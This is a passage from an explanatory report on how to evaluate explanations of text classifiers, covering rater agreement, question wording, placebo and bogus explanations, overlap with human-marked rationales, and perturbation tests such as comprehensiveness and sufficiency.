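
They disagree on two features out of ten, so $D_o = 0.20$. Together they gave twenty answers, ten of each kind. Whichever answer comes out first in a random draw, 10 of the remaining 19 are the opposite, so $D_e = 10/19 \approx 0.53$. Therefore

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.20}{0.53} \approx 0.62$$

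As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 if tentative conclusions are acceptable. Here, 80% raw agreement gives an alpha below both thresholds.

Alpha also depends on which features the researcher picks. If both people say yes to nine of the ten features and again agree on eight, the observed disagreement is still 0.20. But 18 of the 20 answers are now yes, so the expected disagreement falls to 0.19 and alpha to −0.06. This could easily happen in a study that asks only about sensible-looking features. Including some features that most people would reject lets raters show that they can tell plausible features from implausible ones.

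With more than two people, $D_o$ is the share of differing pairs. The previous section's invented table had ten people saying which way "cheap", "fit" and "poor" should count. Ten people form 45 pairs. Of these, 23 pairs differ about "cheap", 28 about "fit" and none about "poor", which makes $D_o = 51/135 \approx 0.38$. The expected disagreement is 0.54, and alpha is only 0.29. (This treats the three possible answers as unordered categories. For ratings from 1 to 5, alpha can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.)

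An alpha of 0.29 means that one person's answer is a poor guide to another's, but the answers still have some value because the average of ten is steadier than a single answer. People may also really differ about whether "fit" points to a complaint, in which case a clearer question wouldn't make them agree. Asking the same people again a week later helps to show why they disagree. If they repeat their answers, they hold different views, but if they change them, they were probably guessing or found the question unclear.

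Features make this harder than measuring a personality trait, because a personality questionnaire only has to measure differences between people. Rossberg and colleagues, who developed the questionnaire on how well people understand features, point out that understanding depends on both the person and the feature, so they planned their sample around the number of features as well as the number of people and statements. The same applies to plausibility, because a study with hundreds of raters and three words gives a precise result for those three words and very little information about others.

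### How wording changes what is measured

Small changes of wording can turn a question about plausibility into a question about something else:

| Question | What the answer measures | What the researcher can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Should "fit" count towards "negative"? | Plausibility | Other people's expectations |
| Did "fit" influence the classifier's decision? | Understanding of the classifier | The classifier's rule, if known |
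| Does this explanation describe the classifier accurately? | Perceived faithfulness | The results of faithfulness tests |
| Are you satisfied with this explanation? | Satisfaction | Ratings of other explanations |

Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, used the second kind of question to test a new type of explanation, which changes the irrelevant features of an input as much as possible while leaving the decision the same. The better-known counterfactual explanation makes the smallest change that would flip the decision.

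After a pilot with 14 people, 113 online participants were told about an imaginary AI that used fixed rules to detect forged historical documents. It classified a document as a forgery if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words and was on light or medium parchment. The year of creation never mattered. For a 40-word document on dark parchment from 150 BC, the alterfactual explanation changed the parchment to light and the year to 200 AD. The counterfactual explanation raised the word count to 51.

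Participants predicted the AI's decision on eight documents, then rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed that each feature was relevant to its decisions. The researchers had written the rules, so they could mark the answers right or wrong. People who saw only alterfactual explanations understood the features' relevance better than people who saw counterfactuals, both types, or no explanation. The advantage came almost entirely from parchment colour, the feature that mattered only for some documents.

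These answers measure understanding. A participant might well think the year is an excellent reason to suspect a forgery, but would be wrong to say that it was relevant to this AI's decision. The researchers chose forged documents because most people know little about them, so that answers would come from the explanations and not from prior knowledge. A plausibility study needs a subject that participants already know something about.

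The alterfactual group's advantage is less certain than it looks. Participants had to press a button to see an explanation, and the researchers moved those who never did so into the group without explanations. The reported statistics imply that only 45 people remained in the three explanation groups. Because they had chosen to look, they may have been more careful than the others from the start. This can't explain why alterfactual explanations did better than counterfactual ones, but it weakens the comparison with the group without explanations.

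In a second study, *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) replaced the imaginary AI with a real neural network that told ankle boots from sneakers with 96.7% accuracy. The 131 participants, all aged 18 to 29, responded to four statements, each claiming that a particular feature influenced the AI's decision. Two features were relevant to the network (whether the shoe had a shaft and whether it had a raised heel) and two were irrelevant (the width of the shaft and the shoe's colour and pattern). The instructions were to rely on the examples, "not on what you personally think should be the case". In the earlier prediction task, participants had also given their own opinion of each shoe. The researchers asked for it only to help people keep their own view apart from the AI's, and never analysed it.

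This time the four groups did about equally well on the relevance statements, and people who had seen no explanations were very good at identifying the relevant features. Mertes and colleagues suggest that participants already had a clear idea of what distinguishes boots from sneakers. If so, some answers were plausibility judgements, despite the instruction, and happened to be correct because the network used the features that people would use. The participants without explanations had also seen the network's decisions on eight shoes, so they had some evidence about it. To tell understanding from plausibility, a study needs a model that sometimes relies on features people wouldn't expect.

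The marking was also less reliable than in the first study. Nobody knows the exact rule a neural network follows, so the researchers chose the relevant and irrelevant features from their experience of training it and from LIME and SHAP explanations. They acknowledge that this choice may not be completely accurate. If shoe colour did affect some decisions, a participant who noticed this would have lost marks for a correct answer.

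### Questions that hide the features' names

Another way to stop people from answering from prior knowledge is to hide what the features mean. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) describes a questionnaire about a neural network that detects when students are "gaming the system", meaning getting through tutoring software without trying to learn. Participants see a grid of five consecutive student actions and 24 features, which are labelled only v01 to v24. A cell is blue if the feature is present in that action. Smaller grids beside it show the patterns that the network uses to detect gaming.

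In one task, participants say whether the network would classify the actions as gaming and which pattern they match. In another, they pick the one change that would alter the decision, such as adding v07 to the second action. A participant can answer every question correctly by comparing coloured squares, without knowing anything about students or tutoring.

Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that without meaningful names, it is impossible to evaluate whether the explanations are plausible. They consider this a real gap because they regard plausibility as a precondition for understanding an explanation properly. Their example of an implausible explanation is that a student must be disengaged because they did well on a problem, and a participant who sees only "v12" instead of a meaningful name can't object to it.

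They also argue that the share of correct answers measures faithfulness, since people could hardly predict the network's output from an inaccurate explanation. This argument works here because the patterns come directly from the network. But in general, an explanation could contain the right answer without giving the right reasons, like the highlights Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which revealed whether a model was right.

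Hidden names would be useful for comparison. A researcher could show one group the real feature names and another group the codes, and ask both which features influenced the decision. If the group with real names did worse whenever the model used an unexpected feature, their expectations evidently interfered with their answers.

### Do people notice differences in faithfulness?

When researchers vary a property of an explanation, they often add a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed the variation. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) used such checks in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, a study of which explanations help with which tasks. They compared explanations built to be faithful, sparse (giving few features nonzero scores), robust (staying the same from one case to the next), or both sparse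 and robust.

Participants looked after imaginary aliens with measurements such as glow, antenna length and pulse rate. The study never mentioned AI, since people's trust in AI varies. Instead, an "alien researcher" supplied the explanations as lists of scores. Depending on the task, participants diagnosed an alien, judged whether its risk score would go up or down, or decided whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement. Each person saw one type of explanation, practised on ten cases with the correct decisions shown, and then answered 30 test questions. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, and a typical group had about ten people.

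In a survey at the end, participants rated statements about the alien researcher's information from −3 to +3. To measure faithfulness, they rated whether the information was accurate about how measurements affect alien health, and to measure robustness, whether it "does not change much". Each type of explanation scored highest on the statement for its own property, so people rated the faithful explanations as the most accurate.

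These participants had evidence that most survey respondents lack. In training they saw the correct decisions and could compare them with the explanations. One participant in the forbidden-measurement task doubted the alien researcher because the explanation gave glow a score of 0 even in cases where the doctor had used it. A reader who sees only the mount review, the verdict and the highlighted words has no such cases to compare, so this result does not show that such readers can recognise a faithful explanation.

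To the researchers' surprise, faithful explanations also scored highly on sparsity, although they were not sparse. In the forbidden-measurement task, they had nonzero scores for about nine features on average, while the sparse explanations had two. The statement for sparsity was that the information "narrows the number of measurements I have to look at". Nofshin and colleagues suspect that people took this to mean that the information was useful. That seems likely in the forbidden-measurement task, where a participant with a faithful explanation only had to check whether the score for glow was zero, so the explanation did narrow down what to look at. A more literal statement, such as "most of the scores were zero", would have been harder to read this way.

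The same problem may affect the faithfulness statement. People who found the information useful may have tended to agree with anything positive about it, including that it was accurate. The study can't rule this out, but its performance data offer some support for the ratings in the forbidden-measurement task, where people with faithful explanations made significantly better decisions than each of the other groups.

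One person sorted all the participants' written strategies into categories such as "reasonable" use and "misuse" of the explanation, so agreement between raters is an open question here too. If a second person had sorted them independently, the researchers could have calculated alpha for the categories.

### Explanations with no information in them

Medical trials compare a drug with a placebo because patients often feel better after taking any pill. People may likewise respond well to any explanation. Psychologists found decades ago that people will accept an empty reason for a small request, and later researchers borrowed the term "placebic" for explanations that convey nothing.

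Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran an experiment with such a control. Their 796 online participants each made ten comparisons between two models that predicted the nightly price of an Airbnb listing. These models output a price, so they are not classifiers, but the explanations were familiar bar charts of the highest-scoring features. In each comparison, participants saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing and said which model would be more accurate on new listings. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer.

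The instructions told participants to use their intuition about which features might go with higher or lower prices. In effect, they had to judge whether each model's reasons were plausible and choose accordingly. One group saw SHAP scores, and two others saw the weights of simple linear models called ridge and lasso. The placebo group saw random scores. Some participants saw models with 19 numerical features, and others saw models with eight more, mostly categories such as the type of room. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

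| Models shown | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 19 features | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| With more features | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
| Overall | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 |

Overall, random scores did slightly better than ridge and lasso. They reached 60.2% with the larger set of features, although these charts contained no information about the models. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people without other information chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they saw, even though the instructions warned against relying on this. That strategy would have been right for five of the ten listings with the smaller set of features and six of the ten with the larger set, which is close to the results. The researchers note that confirming this explanation would require another experiment.

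The best result for SHAP was 9.3 percentage points above the result for the placebo group, which saw random scores. Without that group, the gain would have looked like 19.5 points over guessing. Even the smaller gain may overstate how much SHAP helped. With the larger set of features, the two models behind the SHAP charts differed much more in accuracy on the test listings (0.65 against 0.29) than the two behind the ridge charts (0.61 against 0.46), so the better model may have been easier to spot for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

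Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, studied what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Eighty people each judged whether ten songs had come first or last in past Eurovision Song Contests, based on the lyrics and a short audio clip. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI and could change their answers. There was no AI, and the researchers generated predictions that were right half the time and contradicted many of each person's choices.

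Half of the participants also received a written explanation for each prediction. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most. (In early trials without the random line, ChatGPT used real knowledge about the songs, which made the explanations too convincing for the study's purpose.)

The explanations didn't make people follow the AI more often. In both groups, participants adopted the AI's answer in about 8% of the cases where it contradicted theirs. Seven people changed at least one answer in the group with explanations, and ten did in the group without. The group with explanations reported somewhat more trust, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences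 in trust or in switching to the AI's answer.

Twenty-three people in the explanation group also said how plausible they had found the explanations. Ten called them very, fairly or somewhat plausible. Another five found them plausible but thought that the AI had too little information, and one found each explanation plausible but noticed that they contradicted each other. Two compared them to what a human might say, three were unsure, and two called them implausible. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, and nobody pointed this out, although participants had been told that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

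The study had no group with genuine explanations, so it can't show whether people would have rated those higher. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) included such a group in *Beyond Satisfaction*, though they tested explanations of a calculator's advice, not a classifier's decisions. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for claiming Social Security, the US state pension, in invented cases. During ten practice cases, one group saw informative explanations, another saw placebo explanations that added nothing new, and a third saw none. In ten further cases without help, the informative group made smaller errors than the placebo group, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations.

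These experiments suggest that ratings collected without a control are hard to interpret. Suppose people approve of 80% of the words in a classifier's explanations. If they approve of 30% of words chosen at random from the same reviews, they are clearly distinguishing good reasons from bad ones. If they approve of 70% of the random words, most of their approval does not depend on which words were chosen. Likewise, the relevance ratings that Balek and colleagues collected for GPT-4o's proposed features would be easier to interpret alongside ratings of randomly chosen features.

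Random features and bogus explanations test different things. If people approve of random words, the question isn't measuring plausibility. But a well-written bogus explanation is plausible, so the question may be working perfectly when people approve of it, though their approval isn't evidence of how the model reached its decision.

### Recent questionnaires

Using a questionnaire that someone has already validated can save a researcher much of this work. The one by Rossberg and colleagues comes closest to measuring feature-level plausibility, with three statements about a feature's link to the outcome. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together, and found that these statements formed a separate group from the ones about understanding. This supports reporting the two groups separately.

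But the questionnaire is for use before anyone has built a model. Respondents judge whether a credit score is a sensible input for predicting missed payments in general, not whether one applicant's score was a good reason for rejecting that applicant. In an early draft, Rossberg and colleagues used the label "Faithfulness" for a group of statements that included "I think the feature should be included in the inputs", which is a statement about plausibility in this report's terms. A scale's label is therefore a poor guide to what it measures, so researchers need to read the individual statements.

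Other recent instruments measure opinions of a whole system or its explanations rather than of a single feature. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a scale for how predictable a system seems. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018. The scale's eight statements cover, for example, whether the explanations are satisfactory, complete and detailed enough, and none is about a single feature. Mertes and colleagues used versions of the scale in both their studies and found no significant differences in satisfaction between types of explanation, even where one type had clearly improved people's understanding or predictions.

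*Rubrik's Cube* (2025) includes plausibility among its criteria for judging written explanations. An evaluator can mark an explanation down if the evidence in it seems implausible, but that evidence may or may not correspond to a feature of a classifier. None of these instruments includes a validated question about whether a named feature is a good reason for a particular decision. A researcher could adapt the three statements from Rossberg and colleagues, for instance by asking whether "fit" should count towards "negative" in this review, but would then have to test the new wording.

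### Designing a sound study

To find out how plausible people find the mount classifier's reasons across a few dozen reviews, a researcher would first run a small pilot in which people answer the questions and then explain in their own words what they thought each one meant. This would probably have revealed the problem with the sparsity statement in the alien study. A pilot can also show whether people know enough to answer. Before their main study, Spillner and colleagues tried out the song task on ten people. Those who had only the artist, country and lyrics were right 66% of the time, and those who also saw a video of the performance were right 84% of the time. The researchers chose to use lyrics plus a 20-second clip.

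In the main study, several people should judge each word, and some of them should judge the same words again later. The researcher can then report alpha together with the spread of answers for each word, so readers can see whether people disagree about most words or only a few, such as "fit".

The words from the classifier's explanations should be mixed with words drawn at random from the same reviews, without showing which are which. The difference between the two sets' approval rates is more informative than the approval rate for the explanations alone.

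Some questions should have answers that hardly anyone would dispute. For example, "poor" should count towards "negative", and "the" shouldn't count at all. Including questions of both kinds, so that the right answer is sometimes "no", avoids the weakness in the study by Qu and colleagues, where "yes" was always right. The researcher should decide in advance how many mistakes will exclude a participant, and report how many people were excluded. In the alien study, comprehension checks removed 131 of 287 people, and those who remained may have been unusually attentive.

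Finally, the study should record what participants do as well as what they say. For example, it could let them overrule the classifier on each review. If people who reject "fit" as a reason are also more likely to overrule decisions based mainly on that word, their ratings probably reflect a real objection. If they accept those decisions as readily as everyone else, the researcher should ask them why, since they may have objected to the word but still thought the verdict was right.

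## Comparing attribution scores with features people marked in advance

Researchers who question people about individual features need new answers whenever the explanations change. It takes less work to show people some texts with their correct classes and have them mark the words that justify each class. Software can then measure how much any explanation overlaps with the saved marks, and researchers usually report this overlap as the explanation's plausibility. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that does this for eight explanation methods.

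Marking features by hand still takes time. For *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the documents. A film review took about five minutes. An article about a clinical trial took a medical professional about 31 minutes, at an average cost of $13. But once the marks exist, researchers can use them to score any number of explanation methods.

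### Measures of overlap

Suppose people mark "cheap" and "poor" in the mount review. Explanation A consists of "fit" and "poor", and explanation B of "cheap" and "poor". If $R$ is the set of words in the explanation and $H$ is the set that people marked, intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R \cup H|}$$

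Token F1 combines two other fractions. Precision is the share of the explanation's words that people marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the explanation contains:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Words in both sets | 1 ("poor") | 2 ("cheap", "poor") |
| Words in either set | 3 | 2 |
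| IoU | 1/3 | 1 |
| Precision | 1/2 | 1 |
| Recall | 1/2 | 1 |
| Token F1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Explanation B gets a perfect score even though it is the unfaithful one. DeYoung and colleagues point out that agreement with human marks does not show that the model relied on the marked words.

Their benchmark also uses a stricter measure, IOU F1, which counts a phrase in the explanation as a match only if its IoU with a marked phrase is above 0.5. Suppose someone marks "the fit was poor". The explanation "fit was poor" has an IoU of 3/4 and counts as a full match. "Poor" alone has an IoU of 1/4 and doesn't count, though its token F1 is 0.4.

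Token F1 and IOU F1 can rank classifiers differently. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) tested several classifiers on a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, using LIME to explain the decisions. The language model BERT scored higher than an older type of neural network on token F1 (0.47 against 0.39) but lower on IOU F1 (0.12 against 0.17).

Both measures need a rationale, so someone has to decide how many of the highest-scoring words to include in it. Mathew and colleagues took the top five because people had marked about five words per post. For the mount review, taking the top three scores instead of the top two, and ignoring their signs, would add "cheap" to explanation A and raise its token F1 from 0.5 to 0.8. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports results for five cutoffs, from the top 10% of features to the top 50%.

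The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require a single cutoff. Software ranks all the words by attribution score, lowers the cutoff one word at a time, and records precision and recall at each step. The area is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each marked word's position in the ranking. If the software ignores the signs of the scores behind explanation A, "fit" ranks first, "poor" second and "cheap" third. Precision is 1/2 at "poor" and 2/3 at "cheap", which gives an AUPRC of 0.58. If it keeps the signs, "cheap" drops to last place among the seven words and the AUPRC falls to 0.39.

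An AUPRC means little without a comparison with random scores. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiments, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.014 on the clinical trial articles, where people had marked very little of the text, and 0.594 on a set of short commonsense questions. LIME had an AUPRC of 0.544 on those questions, which is worse than random.

Importance mass also uses the whole list of scores. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, define it as the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on marked features:

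$$\text{IM} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

For the mount review, importance mass is (0.05 + 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.5. They used it on images, where the marked pixels were those of the object to be classified. Unlike recall, importance mass does not fall when an explanation leaves out some of the marked features, so a method that put all its weight on "poor" would score 1. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) defends this property of a similar measure, arguing that a model may need only part of the valid evidence.

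### People mark different words

People may mark different words in the same review. Suppose two people mark "cheap" and "poor" in the mount review, and a third marks the phrase "fit was poor". If researchers keep only the words that a majority marked, B scores 1 on token F1 and A scores 0.5, as before. If they keep all four words that anyone marked (the union), A and B tie at 0.67. They could also give each word a value equal to the share of people who marked it, which is 1 for "poor", 2/3 for "cheap" and 1/3 for "fit" and "was".

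Real annotators disagree this much and more. El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, had ten data scientists mark words in 1,973 sentences from film reviews, with more than one person marking each sentence. The union averaged 3.1 words per sentence, but the words that everyone had marked averaged only 0.9. In 934 sentences there was no such word. (Of these, 82 had no marks at all because they required outside knowledge. One example is "not even the hanson brothers can save it".)

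DeYoung and colleagues report more agreement. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was between 0.62 and 0.85 on six datasets. On three of those datasets, however, they compared each person's marks with a majority vote that included that person, which makes agreement look higher than it is.

The instructions given to the people marking the text also affect the comparison. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had online workers mark 100 sentences from film reviews, using seven versions of the instructions. Workers who saw examples with long marked phrases marked 45% of the words on average. Workers told to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident of the sentiment marked 21%, and agreed with each other more than workers given any other instructions. The instructions also changed how explanation methods ranked.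 Integrated gradients matched the workers' markings best under the removal instruction (kappa 0.47, against 0.42 for plain gradients), but matched them less well than plain gradients when workers had seen the examples with long phrases (0.34 against 0.41).

Chiang and Lee picked these workers by hand after trials with less selective recruitment went badly. In one trial, with a second dataset, about 17% of submissions had no marked words, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject such submissions. Some other workers just marked the first word.

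### Hate speech in English and Portuguese

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two datasets to examine how this disagreement affects the scores. HateXplain, which Mathew and colleagues built, has about 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab. Three people sorted each post into "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". HateBRXplain, by Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto (2025), has 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts sorted into "offensive" and "not offensive".

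| Dataset | Alpha for labels | Alpha for rationales |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (English) | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain (Portuguese) | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Only the Portuguese labels are reliable enough for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule of thumb. The average IoU between annotators was 0.35, apparently for the English posts, and 0.67 for the Portuguese comments. Explanation A's IoU of 1/3 for the mount review is close to the lower figure, so an explanation with that score on the English posts may match one person's marks about as closely as another person's marks would.

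Some of the disagreement about words comes from disagreement about the label. One English post insults liberals who support immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and marked words such as "islamic" and "immigration". The third called it merely offensive and also marked "idiot", which a majority vote discards. "Idiot" is a better reason to call the post offensive than to call it hate speech, so the third annotator was answering a slightly different question when marking words.

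Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on different versions of the marks and used the classifiers' attention weights (internal weights on the words) as explanations. The table shows results for one training method, SRA. The two graded versions differ in their loss function, the formula for the error that training is meant to reduce.

| Marks used in training | English: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Portuguese: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
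|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Randomly sampled words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Graded (KL divergence) | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Graded (soft loss) | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

(The formula for IOU F1 in their appendix is algebraically the same as token F1. Since the reported values differ, they presumably used the version with a 0.5 threshold, which their main text describes.)

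They conclude that graded and other "softer" marks generally score better on the measures than majority marks, but these plausibility scores only partly support that. Graded marks did best on two of the three measures in English, but majority marks did best on all three in Portuguese. The two graded versions also differ from each other by more than the better one differs from the majority version, so the loss function seems to matter at least as much as the marks. The graded versions used graded labels as well as graded rationales, so it is hard to credit any gains to the rationales alone. Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

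The strong English result for randomly sampled words is odd, though not very surprising if the sample came from words that at least one person had marked. If the sample came from all the words in a post, the result would suggest that IOU F1 is weak evidence of whether a classifier has learned what people consider important.

Muscato and colleagues also calculated how closely the measures track each other across their classifiers:

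| Pair of measures | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| IOU F1 and token F1 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Token F1 and AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| IOU F1 and AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The two measures that need a cutoff mostly agree, but IOU F1 and AUPRC can rank two classifiers' explanations in opposite orders of plausibility. With a second training method, MRP, the English classifier trained on majority marks got an IOU F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745, while the one trained on the union of marks got 0.495 and 0.239. The correlations are rough because they rest on only about ten versions per dataset. With ten, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9.

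For the same reason, their mixed correlations between overlap and faithfulness measures are weak evidence either way. In a larger comparison, with about 400 texts per model, *ICE* (2026) found almost no correlation between IoU with human marks and the results of a faithfulness test.

### Rating faithfulness from highlights

Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate explanations of 40 English posts. They deliberately chose a mix of right and wrong labels with right and wrong rationales. The raters saw each post, the predicted label and the highlighted words, and gave scores from 1 to 5. The instructions for plausibility included the question "Would you select similar words or phrases to justify the given label?" For faithfulness, raters judged whether the highlights reflected what had probably influenced the model, and the instructions included the question "If the highlighted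 tokens were removed, would the prediction likely change?"

The first question works well for a whole rationale, and anyone who understands the post can answer it. For the second, the raters couldn't remove the words and rerun the classifier, so they could only imagine how they themselves would read the remaining text.

The mount review shows how a rater can misjudge both explanations. Without the words in explanation B, the review reads "mount and the fit was". No complaint remains, so a rater would expect the verdict to change and give B a high score for faithfulness. Without the words in explanation A, it reads "cheap mount and the was", which still contains a complaint, so A would get a low score. But if the attribution scores correctly predict the effect of removing words, removing B's words only lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.75, while removing A's words lowers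 it to 0.45 and flips the verdict.

Muscato and colleagues report low agreement among the raters overall, and describe one post with high agreement and one with low. On the high-agreement post, four of the five raters gave faithfulness a 5 and the other gave it a 3, but these were still guesses. The low-agreement post told girls who join the Boy Scouts that they could bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The highlights included "joining", "real" and "women" but not "sandwiches", which conveys much of the stereotype. Plausibility scores for this post ranged from 1 to 4, yet three raters gave faithfulness a 4. It would be safer to call such ratings "perceived faithfulness".

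### What marks leave out

If someone leaves a word such as "fit" unmarked, the reason is unclear. They may have considered it and rejected it, overlooked it, or stopped after finding enough evidence elsewhere. Asking about specific words directly would distinguish "no" from "not sure", and would prompt people to consider words they hadn't thought of. For example, probably nobody would mark "problems" as a sign of a good review, but some people might accept it after seeing phrases like "no more problems".

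People leave out much of the evidence when they only have to justify a label. In one sample of the film reviews used by DeYoung and colleagues, the original marks covered 7.45% of the text. When annotators had to mark all the evidence, in a smaller sample, the share was 19.10%. For the clinical trial articles, it rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. An explanation that picks out valid evidence the annotators left unmarked therefore gets a lower precision score than it should.

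Marks usually don't indicate which class a word supports, either. If the classifier had called the mount review "positive" because of "cheap" and "poor", its explanation would still match the marks perfectly, though hardly anyone would accept "poor" as a reason for a positive verdict. Mathew and colleagues describe a real case in which BERT gave weight to several of the words people had marked in a hateful post but classified the post as merely offensive. Overlap scores for wrong decisions therefore need to be reported separately.

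Some decisions have no marks to compare attribution scores with. In HateXplain, annotators didn't mark anything in posts they considered normal, and in HateBRXplain, only the 3,500 offensive comments have rationales. Overlap scores therefore can't show when a classifier labels a comment inoffensive for a bad reason, but researchers can ask people directly about any decision.

The labels behind the marks may also be wrong, in which case the marks are reasons for the wrong class. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the classifier disagreed with the HateXplain labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. They did not review the posts on which the classifier agreed with the label, so the rate of problematic labels in the rest of the dataset cannot be inferred from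 this result.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) warn in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* that a low overlap score may come from a poor explanation method, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. Incomplete or careless marking may also lower the score. Instead of measuring overlap, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave people tasks, such as looking at the words that two classifiers had relied on and saying which classifier was more reasonable.

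A researcher could also combine the two approaches by using saved marks to find the words on which people and the explanation differ, then asking a few people about only those words. If they accept "fit" as a reason, the marks were incomplete. If they reject it, and removing "fit" changes the classifier's output substantially, the fault is probably in the classifier. The researcher should also include some of the matching words and ask about their direction, because explanation B matches the marks perfectly and people would otherwise never review it.

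## Numerical tests of faithfulness

Explanation B matches the human marks on the mount review perfectly, but evidence of which words the classifier used has to come from the classifier itself. A perturbation test gets this evidence by editing the review, running the classifier again and recording how the probability changes, so nobody has to judge whether a word is a good reason for the decision.

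### Removing the rationale, then keeping only the rationale

A basic test of a rationale has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the full input and record the predicted class and its probability.
2. Delete the words in the rationale and run the classifier on what remains.
3. Record the new probability of the original class, even if the classifier now prefers another.
4. Go back to the full input, delete everything except the rationale, and record the probability again.
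5. Repeat the procedure with other rationales of the same length, including randomly chosen ones.

DeYoung and colleagues turned the first four steps into two formulas:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = p(x) - p(x_R)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the class predicted for the full input $x$. The input without the rationale $R$ is $x_{\setminus R}$, and $x_R$ is the rationale alone. The invented results for the mount review are:

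| | Explanation A ("fit", "poor") | Explanation B ("cheap", "poor") |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "negative", full review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the explanation's words | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| With only the explanation's words | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.24 |

Explanation A does better on both measures. Deleting its words, "fit" and "poor", flips the decision, and those two words alone produce almost the original probability. The classifier still calls the review negative without B's words, "cheap" and "poor". A is therefore more faithful, although B matches the human marks better.

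A long rationale has an unfair advantage. If the rationale were the whole review, its sufficiency would be a perfect 0. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore also calculate both measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

Random rationales matter for a similar reason. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes Cedar, a system that cites tens of features for each patient. Deleting them all would remove most of the patient's record, so a large change in the prediction might only reflect the amount of missing data. The researchers mask the cited features one at a time and also mask random features from the pool that Cedar could have cited. They report sufficiency as 1 minus the size of the change, so that higher is better for both measures. Anyone comparing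 figures from different papers has to check for such differences in definition.

### Testing the scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which words are in the rationale. If A's method had given "fit" a score of 0.025 instead of 0.25, and "poor" 0.020 instead of 0.20, the rationale would be the same and so would both results. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also tests the sizes and signs of the scores. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change that the scores predict and the change that the tester observes:

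$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - \left[f(x) - f(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

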